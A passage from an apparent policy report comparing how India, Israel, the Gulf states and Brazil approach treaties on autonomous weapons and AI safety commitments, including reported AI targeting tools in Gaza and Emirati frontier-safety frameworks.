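Like the REAIM documents and the US-led Political Declaration, the framework calls for testing and for systems that behave predictably. India's refusal to endorse those texts therefore does not mean that it rejects such precautions. But because the framework is national rather than international, India can change it at any time without telling anyone, and it gives neighbours little reassurance. The framework is also mainly about whether a system works as its designers intended. Supporters of a treaty are more concerned with which decisions a weapon should never make without a human, and testing cannot settle that question.

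### The New Delhi summit and the turn to access

India has been much more willing to lead on civilian AI, and it has used that position to shift the discussion away from safety. The summits' names reflect the shift, from the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley to the AI Action Summit in Paris and then India's AI Impact Summit.

CADE lists the seven pillars, or "chakras", of the New Delhi declaration: human capital, access for social empowerment, trustworthy AI, energy efficiency, AI for science, democratising AI resources, and economic growth and social good. Most of the initiatives under them aim to spread AI. A Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI promotes wider access to basic AI tools and support for local innovation. A Global AI Impact Commons is meant to help countries copy applications that have worked elsewhere, and a playbook on workforce development covers retraining.

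Safety comes under the pillar on trustworthy AI, whose main initiative is a Trusted AI Commons, a voluntary platform for technical resources and best practices. CADE's summary does not mention thresholds of intolerable risk, testing models before release or catastrophic harm. The companies' commitments at Seoul in 2024 had directly covered such thresholds. The Paris declaration was already mostly about open and inclusive AI, so India did not start the shift away from safety, but development became the organising idea at New Delhi.

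India's interest in access to technology predates the summits. After its nuclear tests of 1974 and 1998, other countries restricted its access to advanced technology. It sponsors a regular First Committee resolution on the role of science and technology in international security, which the committee adopted without a vote in November 2025. According to the automatic transcript in UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting* (2025), France, speaking also for the United Kingdom and the United States, said that it understood the need for the resolution but that none of the main weapons treaties gives a state the right to obtain technology from others.

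The dispute resumed in January 2025, when the outgoing Biden administration announced caps on the number of advanced AI chips that most countries, including India, could buy. The Trump administration dropped the plan that May. To the Indian government, a safety rule that countries with frontier developers write for everyone else can look like another way to ration technology.

### What India's AI Safety Institute does

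India's government announced its AI Safety Institute in January 2025 as part of the IndiaAI Mission, a programme of about $1.2 billion that also pays for computing power, datasets and Indian models. The institute commissions projects from universities and research centres on subjects such as reducing bias, detecting deepfakes, making models forget particular data and auditing algorithms. These projects mostly address problems that Indian users of AI already face. The British institute, by comparison, spends much of its effort testing whether frontier models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. The Indian institute has no regulatory powers, and the government's AI governance guidelines of November 2025 rely mainly on existing law and voluntary measures.

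India was not one of the ten founding members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024. India's own institute did not yet exist, so its absence was not a refusal. But India was still not listed as a member in December 2025, when the network adopted a new name referring to measurement and evaluation. Kenya is a member, so a country does not need a frontier developer to join. Membership would let India help design the shared tests that other governments use on frontier models, and would commit it to very little.

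### Has access displaced safety?

Critics of the new agenda argue that the summits were valuable as the one regular occasion when many governments, including the United States and China, discussed catastrophic risk from AI. Governments already discuss development, skills and infrastructure in several UN bodies. If each host adds topics, leaders have less time for the original one, and the companies that promised at Seoul to set risk thresholds face less pressure to show they have done so.

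Narendra Modi, India's prime minister, had already answered this point at the Paris summit, arguing that AI governance should ensure access for all as well as manage risks, especially in the Global South, where computing power, skills, data and money are scarcest. On this view, a government that has no part in the technology has little influence over how others make it safe and little reason to accept limits on it. A declaration that poorer countries find useful may also bring in governments that would have ignored one about frontier models. The New Delhi text has many more endorsers than the Bletchley one, which gives this some support, although Bletchley's hosts chose the guests and the New Delhi text imposed no binding commitments.

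The reply is a good reason to add access to the agenda, but it does not explain why a declaration with seven pillars left out a commitment on testing the most capable models. That commitment would have placed no burden on the poorer endorsers, because almost none of them builds such models.

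## Israel: existing law is enough

Israel argues that states do not need a treaty on autonomous weapons because international humanitarian law already governs them, while India leaves open whether a treaty will eventually be needed. In remarks sent to the UN Secretary-General in 2024, Israel called that law "a sufficient legal framework" for any future use of these weapons in armed conflict. Israel shares India's preference for the CCW, for consensus and for keeping the word "lethal", but it could get all three and still oppose new rules.

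### What the law already covers

The main rules of humanitarian law govern attacks rather than particular technologies. They require armies to distinguish civilians from fighters, avoid excessive harm to civilians, and take feasible precautions when planning attacks. Armies have applied these rules to aircraft, missiles and drones without a new treaty for each. INSS (2018), an Israeli institute for security research, wrote that no law specifically restricted autonomous weapons and that using them was legal as long as the user kept to the laws of war.

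Israel also separates legal rules from ideas that may help people follow them, such as control, predictability and reliability. It points out that no rule of international law requires "human control" over weapons, and regards control as one possible means of obeying the law. On this reading, a commander who can attack lawfully without controlling each step is not required to do so.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) agrees with Israel that existing law covers autonomous weapons but disagrees about human control. It argues that the law places its duties on people, who cannot make the judgements the law requires unless they can foresee and limit what a weapon does. Its president, Mirjana Spoljaric, told the UN Security Council in November 2026 that no weapon should put the conduct of hostilities "beyond the limits of human control" (*ICRC president*, 2026).

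Suppose engineers built a machine that distinguished soldiers from civilians more reliably than the average soldier does. Under Israel's reasoning, a commander could use it in any attack that met the ordinary rules. The ICRC would still ask whether the commander could foresee its effects, and since 2021 it has recommended that states prohibit autonomous weapons that target people. That recommendation rests partly on ethics. Israel is right that present law contains no such ban, which is also why the ICRC wants new law.

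Israel has joined the CCW protocols on landmines and blinding lasers, accepting specific rules on weapons that the general law already covered. A defender of its position could answer that a blinding laser has one effect, which a treaty can easily prohibit, whereas autonomy is a function that many different weapons share. This is a good argument against a total ban, but it is less persuasive against limits on use, because the landmine protocol consists largely of such limits.

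The law that Israel calls sufficient is also less detailed for Israel than for most states. Unlike more than 170 states, Israel does not belong to the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions that spells out the rule against excessive civilian harm and requires governments to review new weapons. It accepts that the core rules bind it as customary law, which arises from the consistent practice of states, but custom leaves more to each army's interpretation. Panama has raised a different gap, telling the expert group that humanitarian law is not the only branch of international law that applies in armed conflict, according to UN Transcripts.

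### Judgement before the attack and during it

Israel denies that its position takes people out of the decision. In *Human Element in the use of lethal force*, Segev (2019) told the expert group on behalf of Israel's foreign ministry that human judgement would "always be an integral part" of any process involving these weapons. People decide how a weapon will behave when they design, program and test it. Lawyers review it, and officials may approve it subject to conditions. A commander then decides whether to use it in a particular place and can confine it to a fixed area or period. Whoever makes that decision is responsible for its lawfulness.

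This fairly describes how armies acquire and use weapons, but its weakness is that circumstances change after launch. Suppose a crew checks an area for civilians, then launches a munition that will search it for radar signals for half an hour. Ten minutes later, an ambulance stops beside the radar. The programmers could not have known about the ambulance, and the commander knew only what the area looked like at launch. To protect the people in the ambulance, someone must be able to watch and call off the attack, or the time limit must be so short that little can change.

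The two sides are closer on this point than their language suggests. The ICRC wants limits on where, for how long and against what targets an autonomous weapon may operate. Segev described two of the same limits, but as measures a commander applies "if deemed necessary", while the ICRC wants states to make them compulsory.

Other governments ask for more than judgement. Stop Killer Robots (2024), a summary of states' submissions that year, quotes Argentina's call for "significant human control" over a weapon's critical functions and for enough knowledge to understand how it works. Argentina nevertheless abstained on the resolution the following year. In the expert group, Greece called human judgement and control of paramount importance and accepted draft wording that joined the two terms. Such wording helps a text pass because Israel can stress "judgement" and other states "control", but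 it doesn't settle how much control a commander must have.

### Accuracy and the number of attacks

Israel also argues that autonomous weapons may serve humanitarian as well as military aims and help armies comply with the law. At a CCW meeting in 2017, it had already called for more study of such benefits and asked states to avoid "apocalyptic scenarios". Russia's delegate went further, saying that these weapons can be far more effective than a human operator and make errors less likely, according to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 26th plenary meeting* (2025).

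The claim is worth taking seriously because a machine does not fire out of fear, tiredness or revenge, and a munition that recognises its target can abort if the target is not there. But if faulty intelligence leads to the wrong person being chosen as the target, a more precise weapon is more likely to kill that person.

Autonomy may also change how often an army attacks. If it halved the number of civilians killed in each attack but tripled the number of attacks, total civilian deaths would rise by half. The 2025 resolution, as Stop Killer Robots quotes it, includes a concern that these weapons could lower the threshold for conflict. Israel did not address either effect in its 2024 remarks.

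### Defensive weapons and the definition

In 2024, Israel objected to judging a weapon's legality by its capabilities alone, without considering where an army will use it and how much human input it will receive. This objection is close to a common argument against a ban, that a loosely defined prohibition would take away defences that save lives, but Israel did not make that argument then.

The expert group's working description gives Israel a practical reason for concern because it covers weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. That plausibly includes Trophy, a system on many Israeli tanks that detects an incoming missile and fires at it faster than a crew could approve the shot. It would also include a drone that hunts for people.

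That is a reason to set different rules for different uses, as most supporters of a treaty propose. The ICRC would prohibit weapons that target people or whose effects the user cannot adequately predict, and would regulate the rest. A system that fires only at incoming missiles could remain legal. The Associated Press similarly described a November 2026 proposal by Brazil and six other states as rules to "prevent or limit" killing by machines without human control.

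The complaint about loose definitions has also become weaker. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) praised the group's draft elements for capturing areas of agreement among the parties, and in September 2026 the parties accepted a definition. Israel may still dispute its exact scope, and wants every text to keep the word "lethal". Iran cited the loss of that word as a reason for abstaining in 2025.

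### From abstaining to voting no

Israel published most of its objections while it was still abstaining, so they alone cannot explain its no vote in 2025. In 2024 it warned that initiatives outside the CCW would duplicate and fragment the work, yet it abstained on that year's resolution, which created such an initiative. It voted no in 2025, even though that year's text ordered no new meetings.

A likelier cause is the paragraph that pointed towards negotiations. According to Reaching Critical Will, it drew five no votes in the committee, more than any other paragraph and as many as the whole resolution. The counts do not show which states cast them, but a government that thinks existing law is enough would find a call to negotiate hard to accept. Fifteen states, including the United Kingdom, Japan and Poland, said in a joint statement recorded by UN Transcripts that any negotiations must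 stay in the CCW and must not prejudge the result, but none of them voted against the resolution.

Israel's other votes that autumn suggest a broader change of attitude. In a submission on military AI earlier in 2025, Israel had pointed to its yes vote on the 2024 military AI resolution and described itself as a constructive voice. In November it voted against the follow-up, and Reaching Critical Will lists no Israeli explanation for the vote. Israel also moved from yes to abstention on the Arms Trade Treaty resolution, complaining of "blatant attempts to politicize our discussions". The United States had moved from yes to no on autonomous weapons the same year.

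Israel was more cooperative on cybersecurity, where the UN process works by consensus and a majority cannot overrule Israel. According to UN Transcripts, it supported creating a permanent forum but insisted that states should first agree on how existing law applies and that they need no new binding instruments. It makes the same argument about autonomous weapons.

The November 2026 review conference gave Israel, like India, most of what it had asked for. The Associated Press report on the outcome does not mention Israel, which did not need to object publicly once Russia had done so.

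### AI targeting in Gaza

Israel's claims about judgement and accuracy can be compared with its conduct of the war in Gaza that began in October 2023. Most of the public evidence comes from journalists' interviews with Israeli soldiers and the military's statements.

The military uses software called the Gospel to propose buildings and other structures as targets. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said in 2023 that such software had produced 100 targets in a single day during the 2021 fighting, whereas analysts had previously found about 50 in Gaza in a year.

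In April 2024 two Israeli news outlets, +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported on a second system, Lavender, which proposes people as targets. Six intelligence officers told them that Lavender rated most residents of Gaza from 1 to 100 by how closely their data resembled that of known militants. Early in the war it marked as many as 37,000 people. The officers said the army knew that about one in ten of Lavender's identifications was wrong, and one described spending about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. They also said commanders would accept 15 or 20 civilian deaths in an attack on a junior militant.

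The military denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said that analysts must independently verify that each target meets the legal definitions. But in a 2023 public talk, the head of data science at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, had described using machine learning to find unknown Hamas members by their similarity to known ones.

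Other investigators raised similar concerns. *The New York Times*, which interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials, reported in December 2024 that Israel had loosened its limits on civilian harm at the start of the war. It also reported that the army ran through much of its list of vetted targets within days and then relied heavily on AI to find more. The military acknowledged changing its rules of engagement but said it had stayed within the law. Human Rights Watch concluded in September 2024 that several of the army's digital tools relied on faulty data and risked causing unlawful attacks. None of these investigators inspected the software, so the figures for Lavender depend on the officers' testimony.

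Lavender and the Gospel recommend targets, which a person approves and a crew attacks. Under the expert group's description, they are not autonomous weapons. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks a target without that approval. A treaty limited to autonomous weapons would therefore not cover the reported use of Lavender. The State of Palestine's *Working Paper* (2024) treated the two kinds of system together, telling the CCW parties that Gaza was a "real-life case" and that many states preferred to discuss the issue in theory.

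If the officers' accounts are accurate, they undermine Israel's claim about human judgement more than its claim about the law. A person approved each target, but nobody can seriously assess the evidence against a suspect in 20 seconds. Humanitarian law already requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target, so Israel is right that a rule exists. But outsiders lack a way to tell whether an army has followed it. Requiring armies to record who approved each target, and on what evidence, would give investigators something to check.

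### The softer texts Israel accepted

Israel has accepted several texts on AI, most of them voluntary or civilian.

| Text | Israel's position | Does it cover military use? |
|---|---|---|
| US-led Political Declaration | Endorsed by 2025 | Yes |
| UN resolutions on military AI | Voted yes in 2024 and no in 2025 | Yes |
| REAIM text, 2026 | Not endorsed | Yes |
| Bletchley and Seoul statements | Signed | No, their subject is civilian AI |
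| Council of Europe convention | Signed in September 2024 | No, it excludes national defence |

In its 2025 submission, Israel listed measures that states should take on military AI, including legal reviews, senior oversight of high-consequence uses and a "responsible chain of human command and control". These measures apply to software that recommends targets as well as to weapons, so the Political Declaration bears more directly on Lavender than any other text Israel has accepted. The Declaration has no enforcement mechanism, and each signatory can decide how much checking counts as appropriate care. Israel evidently accepts the word "control" in a voluntary text but objects to making control a legal requirement.

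### Why a civilian treaty was easier to sign

Israel signed the Council of Europe's binding AI convention in September 2024 and abstained on a non-binding resolution about autonomous weapons three months later. The convention places no obligations on Israel's army because it excludes national defence. It also does not oblige parties to apply it to activities that protect their national security interests. Each government can choose how to apply the convention's principles to private companies, which suits Israel's preference for regulating AI sector by sector. Israel took part in drafting the convention, and its technology firms, which sell heavily abroad, benefit from common standards.

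Israel expects its main opponents to ignore rules on weapons. Iran is not a party to the CCW, and armed groups such as Hamas and Hezbollah cannot join it. During the 2025 debate on arms transfers, an Israeli delegate told the First Committee that such groups do not consider themselves bound by any legal or moral standard, so the only way to stop them is to deny them weapons. By that logic, limits on use would restrain Israel's forces but not its opponents', so controls on supply are more useful to Israel.

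Humanitarian law does not depend on reciprocity, however. Israel's duties to civilians in Gaza remain when Hamas breaks the law, and Israel accepts this for the rules it already recognises. Its enemies' conduct therefore cannot by itself justify refusing a more specific rule. That conduct matters more if the rule would make Israel's forces slower or less effective, because Israel would then face a military disadvantage that its opponents avoided.

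Legal risk may also be a reason for Israel's position, although Israel has not cited it. In November 2024 the International Criminal Court issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, over alleged crimes in Gaza. The case does not depend on AI, but a treaty that required human control would give future courts a more specific standard for judging Israeli commanders. Under the existing general rules, Israel can defend each attack on its own facts.

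## The Gulf states: split votes and large AI ambitions

The six members of the Gulf Cooperation Council (Saudi Arabia, the UAE, Qatar, Kuwait, Bahrain and Oman) have explained their positions on new rules far less than Israel has. They also do not vote together. In December 2025, Saudi Arabia abstained on two resolutions, one on autonomous weapons and one on military AI. No other Arab state, in the Gulf or elsewhere, abstained or voted against either resolution, according to the United Nations.

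### The UAE's change of vote

In 2023 Saudi Arabia had more company, because the UAE and Syria also abstained on autonomous weapons. A year later the UAE voted yes.

India voted yes only after the sponsors had removed much of the wording it disliked. The UAE switched to yes a year earlier, when the resolution still contained that wording and also set up talks in New York, so concessions by the sponsors cannot explain its change.

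American influence does not explain the Gulf states' votes. The United States voted yes in 2023, when the UAE abstained, and no in 2025, when the UAE voted neither yes nor no. All six Gulf states also voted for the 2025 resolution on AI in nuclear command, which the United States opposed, although most of them host American forces and buy American weapons.

The UAE then did little with its new position. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2025 Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) lists no Gulf state among the speakers at the New York talks on 12 and 13 May 2025. Algeria spoke in four of the sessions, Egypt in two, and Kiribati, a small Pacific state, in three. Gulf diplomats may have attended, but the UAE had voted to create these talks and could have said there what it wanted from them.

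### What the Gulf governments have said

The UAE did not explain its position in its main disarmament speech that autumn. The speech, given to the First Committee on 14 October 2025, covered nuclear weapons, Iran, North Korea, cyberattacks and outer space, but not autonomous weapons or military AI (United Arab Emirates, 2025). The UAE called for "robust regulatory frameworks" on cybersecurity and a space environment free of weapons, so it does not object to international rules for new technology as such. The speech was part of the general debate, in which states list their priorities, and delegations can raise particular weapons later in the session. The omission therefore shows only that AI was not among the UAE's main concerns.

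None of the six governments explained its 2025 votes on autonomous weapons or military AI, according to Reaching Critical Will. Saudi Arabia abstained on the weapons text without an individual explanation, as did Argentina, Nicaragua and Türkiye. China and Iran also abstained but explained their votes. Saudi Arabia's reasons are therefore unknown and may differ from theirs.

Group statements add little information about the Gulf states' positions. In October 2025 the UAE aligned itself with statements by the Gulf Cooperation Council, the Arab Group and the Non-Aligned Movement, a bloc of about 120 mostly developing countries. The Arab Group explained its vote on a Japanese nuclear disarmament resolution that year, but not on either AI text. The Non-Aligned Movement clearly called for a binding instrument containing both prohibitions and regulations in a 2018 working paper for the expert group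 in Geneva. All six Gulf states belong to the movement, but so does India, which voted no in 2023. A bloc's position doesn't reliably predict what a member will do, especially if the member did not help write it.

The UAE has said more about AI in general. At the UN Security Council's first debate on AI, in July 2023, the Emirati representative urged governments to agree on rules early but warned against regulating so heavily that innovation suffered. In October 2024 the UAE adopted an official position on international AI policy. It has six principles, including safety, ethics and cooperation, and commits the country to opposing uses of AI that undermine peace. Neither the 2023 statement nor the 2024 position settles whether a commander should have to control an autonomous weapon, or how.

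Saudi Arabia has mostly presented AI as a matter of economic development and ethics. It has hosted global AI summits in Riyadh since 2020, and the 2024 meeting produced a charter of ethical principles for AI in the Islamic world.

Bahrain receives much less attention than its larger neighbours but has gone furthest in committing to norms on military AI. It endorsed the US-led Political Declaration, and in 2024 it joined the United States in leading the declaration's working group on assurance, which deals with how armed forces test systems and check that they work as intended. Bahrain hosts the headquarters of the US Navy's Fifth Fleet and has a small army, so the commitment fits its alliance and places little burden on it. Still, Bahrain took on work that its larger neighbours left to others.

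### Two very different arms industries

The UAE has the most to lose from limits on autonomous weapons because it makes and sells them, or systems close to them. In 2019 it merged some 25 companies into EDGE, a state-owned defence group with annual revenue of about $5 billion. EDGE makes guided munitions, armed drones and several models of loitering munition.

In 2022 EDGE unveiled Hunter 2-S, a swarm of small attack drones. The company said the drones use AI to share information, keep formation and engage targets, and have a high level of decision-making ability. Advertising is poor evidence of what a weapon does, and EDGE's does not specify whether a person approves each target. Whether the swarm counts as an autonomous weapon under the expert group's description depends on this.

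EDGE has also bought expertise abroad. In 2023 it took a majority stake in Milrem Robotics, an Estonian maker of unmanned ground vehicles. In January 2024, about a month after the UAE abstained at the UN, Milrem announced it would supply the Emirati armed forces with 60 combat vehicles, 20 of them large tracked machines able to carry a 30-millimetre cannon. The vehicles can drive themselves, but Milrem's stated policy is that a person must control the weapon. In November 2025 EDGE formed a joint venture with Anduril, an American defence company that specialises in autonomy, to build Omen, an aircraft that takes off vertically. The UAE ordered the first 50.

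Saudi Arabia spends far more on its armed forces but makes much less of its own equipment. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute put Saudi military spending at about $80 billion in 2024, the seventh-largest total in the world. The Saudi government wants local companies to receive at least half of its military spending by 2030. The government says this share rose from 4 per cent in 2018 to almost 25 per cent in 2024. It still depends on foreign designs for drones. In 2023 it ordered Akinci armed drones from the Turkish company Baykar, in a deal that brought part of the production to Saudi Arabia.

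Campaigners have paid these industries little attention. After the first UN vote, Human Rights Watch (2024) listed China, India, Iran, Israel and Türkiye among the states that had voted no or abstained while investing heavily in military AI for autonomous weapons. It left out the UAE, although EDGE had shown its swarm almost two years earlier. In December 2024, Human Rights Watch blamed "a handful of major military powers" for repeatedly blocking treaty negotiations in Geneva, and named India, Israel, Russia and the United States. Saudi Arabia and the UAE could also object in that forum, but have not needed to.

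The UAE moved towards the UN General Assembly resolution while Saudi Arabia stayed outside it, even though the UAE has more autonomous systems to protect. But the resolution placed no limit on EDGE. It stresses "the importance of the role of humans in the use of force", which a government can support while still ordering combat robots.

### Under attack from missiles and drones

Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates have both been attacked with the weapons under discussion. In September 2019 drones and cruise missiles hit the Saudi oil facilities at Abqaiq and Khurais and briefly halted about half the country's oil production. The Houthis, an Iranian-backed movement in Yemen, claimed the attack, but Saudi Arabia and the United States blamed Iran. By the end of 2021 the Saudi-led coalition fighting the Houthis had counted 430 ballistic missiles and 851 armed drones launched at Saudi Arabia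 since 2015, which killed 59 civilians. In January 2022 a Houthi attack on Abu Dhabi killed three people.

Qatar, which had mostly escaped this violence, came under fire twice in 2025. Iran launched missiles at the American air base at Al Udeid in June, and Israel bombed a meeting of Hamas leaders in Doha in September.

The worst attacks came after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, when Iran fired missiles and drones at all six Gulf states. The Emirati defence ministry counted more than 150 ballistic missiles and 500 drones in the first two days. Drones struck two Amazon data centres in the UAE, and a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain.

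Attacks on this scale give governments a strong reason to want automated defences, because operators cannot assess several hundred incoming drones one by one. The Patriot batteries that several Gulf states rely on already have a mode in which the system selects and engages incoming missiles itself. A treaty banning every weapon that can do this would leave Gulf cities more exposed, though most proposals, like the ICRC's, would still allow a battery that fires only at missiles.

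The attacks also give Gulf states a reason to favour rules. Their populations are small, they have few large cities, and much of their wealth is in refineries, desalination plants and now data centres, which are fixed targets for cheap drones. If autonomy lets Iran or the Houthis launch larger swarms without more operators, the Gulf would be among the first places to suffer. But a treaty would restrain the Houthis only if it kept them from getting the technology.

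No Gulf government has publicly linked its UN votes to these attacks. The war did not push any of them into outright opposition, since none was among the five states that voted against the resolution on autonomous weapons in October 2026.

### Computing power as a national project

The UAE and Saudi Arabia both want AI to replace part of their oil income. The UAE appointed the world's first minister for AI in 2017, and its national AI strategy runs to 2031. Its main AI company is G42, an Abu Dhabi group whose chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is also the country's national security adviser. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in 2024. Saudi Arabia set up a national data and AI authority in 2019. In May 2025 it launched Humain, an AI company that its sovereign wealth fund owns and its crown prince chairs.

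Both countries have cheap energy, land and capital, but they rely on American companies for chips and the most capable models. They have announced very large projects.

| State | Project | Main foreign partners | Announced scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | Stargate UAE, in Abu Dhabi | OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco, SoftBank | 1 gigawatt, within a planned campus of 5 gigawatts |
| UAE | Microsoft's cloud and AI investment | Microsoft | $15.2 billion from 2023 to 2029 |
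| Saudi Arabia | Humain data centres | Nvidia, AMD, Amazon, xAI | 1.9 gigawatts by 2030 and about 6 gigawatts by 2034 |
| Qatar | Joint venture between Qai, a state-owned AI company, and Brookfield | Brookfield, a Canadian investor | $20 billion |

The companies have built only part of what they plan. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's advanced GB300 chips, subject to security conditions. That is a small part of what a five-gigawatt campus would need, so each later stage depends on further American approval.

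The UAE and Saudi Arabia have a commercial interest in looking like responsible hosts for other countries' technology, especially on security, because American officials worry that chips or models could leak to China. This interest gives them less reason to support a weapons treaty, because the United States does not want one.

### Which civilian texts they signed

Saudi Arabia and the UAE both joined the Bletchley declaration and the Seoul ministerial statement, which recognised severe risks from frontier AI, but the UAE was the only one of the six Gulf states to sign at Paris. Qatar, Kuwait, Bahrain and Oman did not attend the Bletchley or Seoul summits, so they could not accept or refuse either text.

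The UAE signed the text and has also invested in the Paris agenda. A few days before the summit, it agreed with France to build an up to one-gigawatt data centre campus there, at a cost of €30 billion to €50 billion.

No Gulf state was a founding member of the international network of AI safety institutes, and none had joined by December 2025. The UAE would be an obvious candidate, because it has a university devoted to AI, its own AI models and close ties to the American laboratories whose systems the institutes test.

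### Did the Emirati companies keep their promise?

G42 and the Abu Dhabi government's Technology Innovation Institute (TII) signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in May 2024. The commitments are a more exact test than any summit declaration because signatories promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025.

G42 met the deadline with a few days to spare. Its framework covers the risks that a model could help someone make a biological weapon and that it could carry out serious cyberattacks. G42 sets a capability threshold for each risk and must apply stronger safeguards if a model approaches it. There are four levels of safeguards for the model's release and four for protecting it from theft. An internal board oversees the process, and the company promises outside audits.

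The framework lets G42 presume that one of its models is below the threshold if the model scores lower on public benchmarks than another developer's model that evaluators have already judged to be safely below it. This is sensible for a company that trails the leading laboratories, because it avoids repeating expensive tests. But the presumption could be wrong for a model that is unusually strong in biology or hacking and mediocre elsewhere, since general benchmarks would not reveal that strength.

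G42's framework compares reasonably well with others. Researchers at SaferAI, a French non-profit, graded twelve companies' frameworks in 2025, including G42's, and gave none more than 35 per cent.

It is harder to tell whether G42 follows the framework. In September 2025 it released K2 Think, a reasoning model developed with Abu Dhabi's AI university from a Chinese base model, Alibaba's Qwen. The developers published results on how well the model refused harmful requests and resisted attempts to get around its safeguards. Those tests don't measure what the model can do once its safeguards fail, which is what the framework's thresholds concern. Within hours of the release, a researcher at the security company Adversa AI used the model's visible reasoning to learn how its safeguards worked and then bypassed them. K2 Think was well behind the frontier, so it probably did not cross G42's thresholds,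 but G42 could have published the comparison that its own shortcut requires.

TII has a worse record. METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed published frontier safety policies in December 2025, ten months after the deadline. It found policies from twelve companies, including G42 but not TII.

TII could argue that the promise no longer applies to it, because the commitments define frontier AI as models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. TII came fairly close in 2023, when its 180-billion-parameter Falcon model was among the strongest available for anyone to download. Its models since then have been much smaller, with at most 34 billion parameters in the 2025 generation. But G42 could have made the same argument, and it published a framework anyway. TII also lets anyone download its models, after which it cannot withdraw them or stop users from removing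 their safeguards. It therefore has more need than most developers to decide in advance what it would refuse to release.

No Saudi company signed the commitments. Humain did not exist in May 2024, but it could have published its own framework since then.

### Caution or indifference?

This record may reflect hedging, in which Gulf governments keep on good terms with rival powers to avoid depending on any of them. They rely on the United States for defence and chips, sell much of their oil to China and are across the Gulf from Iran. An abstention offends none of these states very much. It also lets a government join later, once it knows what a treaty would contain, and the UAE's move from abstention to yes fits that pattern. On civilian AI, both Saudi Arabia and the UAE joined the two summit texts most concerned with catastrophic risk.

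Hedging explains Saudi Arabia's abstentions less well than it seems to. Kuwait, Qatar, Bahrain and Oman have similar partners and the same dangerous neighbour, yet they have supported the weapons resolution from the start without any visible penalty. Saudi Arabia also abstained in 2023 and 2024, when its main ally voted yes.

The less favourable reading is that these governments accept limits that require no sacrifice and ignore the rest. Their votes on nuclear command required none, and neither did the Saudi and Emirati signatures at Bletchley, because no Gulf developer trains frontier models. The UAE's conduct in Libya supports this reading. In 2019 a UN panel of experts found that the UAE had violated the Security Council's binding arms embargo on Libya, and linked the UAE to armed drones operating there. The UAE maintains that it respects the embargo. A state's vote for a non-binding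 limit on weapons deserves little weight if the state will break a binding rule about where it sends them.

The UAE seems to take more care over AI safety where its partners are paying attention. American chip suppliers and officials care about G42's safeguards, so G42 published them. They have shown no comparable interest in TII's framework or in whether a person approves each target that an EDGE drone attacks. Indifference alone would not explain why the UAE changed its vote in 2024, and it would have given G42 less reason to write a framework that few people outside the field would read.

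Saudi Arabia has explained too little of its record to support either reading. The Geneva drafting talks in 2027 and 2028 will be a better test of both countries, because a yes vote commits them to nothing. In the talks, they will have to accept or resist particular limits on weapons that the UAE already sells and Saudi Arabia wants to make.

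## Brazil: a treaty supporter outside the military AI declaration

Brazil wants a binding treaty on autonomous weapons and has said much more about its position than the Gulf governments have. Commentators who group it with the states that resist weapons rules usually do so because it has not joined declarations on military AI. The Hindu's *Over 60 nations agree to a joint call to action* reported in February 2023 that India, Brazil and South Africa had not signed the first REAIM text. Later that year, Brazil voted for the UN resolution on autonomous weapons and India voted against it.

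### Work towards a treaty

In August 2018 Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed that the CCW parties negotiate a binding instrument to keep meaningful human control over the critical functions of weapons. The parties did not agree, but Brazil kept a leading role in the talks, and its ambassador Flávio Damico chaired the expert group in 2022 and 2023. In its 2023 report the group agreed that armies must not use autonomous weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law. It also agreed that states should limit a weapon's targets and where and for how long it operates.

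Brazil (2023) described this outcome as "a framework combining prohibitions and regulations" when it explained its vote in the First Committee that autumn. That is generous, because the prohibition only restated existing law. The limits on targets, time and area went further and resemble those the ICRC wants states to make compulsory.

India complained that a resolution in New York would duplicate the Geneva talks, but Brazil voted yes because the expert group "might benefit from fresher views coming from a wider audience". Brazil also advised states to wait for the next CCW meeting before deciding what to do, so at that stage it supported a treaty but was willing to wait for one.

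Its neighbours wanted to move faster, and in February 2023 Brazil joined more than 30 Latin American and Caribbean states in the Belén Communiqué, issued in Costa Rica, which called for urgent negotiation of a binding instrument with both prohibitions and regulations. The Ibero-American summit, which also includes Spain and Portugal, adopted a similar statement a month later.

By 2025 Brazil was pressing harder, telling the First Committee that states could not hand accountability for decisions over life and death to algorithms and that force must remain under "meaningful human control and oversight". Brazil's *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025), delivered in Geneva on behalf of a large group, lists 39 parties to the convention, including France, Germany and Pakistan. By November the group had grown to 42, and Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland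 (2025) submitted a written version on its behalf. The 42, which did not include India, Israel or the Gulf states, considered the expert group's draft a sufficient basis for negotiations within the CCW.

The joint paper is weaker than Brazil's own position in one respect. It mentions only "an instrument", which could also be a voluntary framework, while Brazil (2025) repeated its commitment to a "legally-binding instrument" in a separate paper. The looser wording may be why France and Germany could sign the joint paper and, if BriefTea's summary is accurate, still resist being bound a year later.

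According to WILPF, a women's peace organisation, the number of states ready to negotiate on the draft rose from over 40 to over 70 during one week of talks in March 2026, after a group of African states joined. In November, Brazil was one of the seven states that led the unsuccessful push for a binding protocol.

Brazil gives up less by supporting a treaty than India or Israel would, because no neighbour threatens it and it is not among the leading makers of autonomous weapons. Still, it has spent eight years drafting proposals and recruiting other governments, which takes far more effort than voting yes at the UN.

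### Which voluntary texts Brazil has joined

The obvious explanation for Brazil's absence from REAIM is that it dislikes voluntary rules written by small groups of states and prefers law made at the UN. If so, it should also have stayed out of other such texts. The table lists voluntary texts that governments agreed outside the UN.

| Text | Subject | Brazil's position |
|---|---|---|
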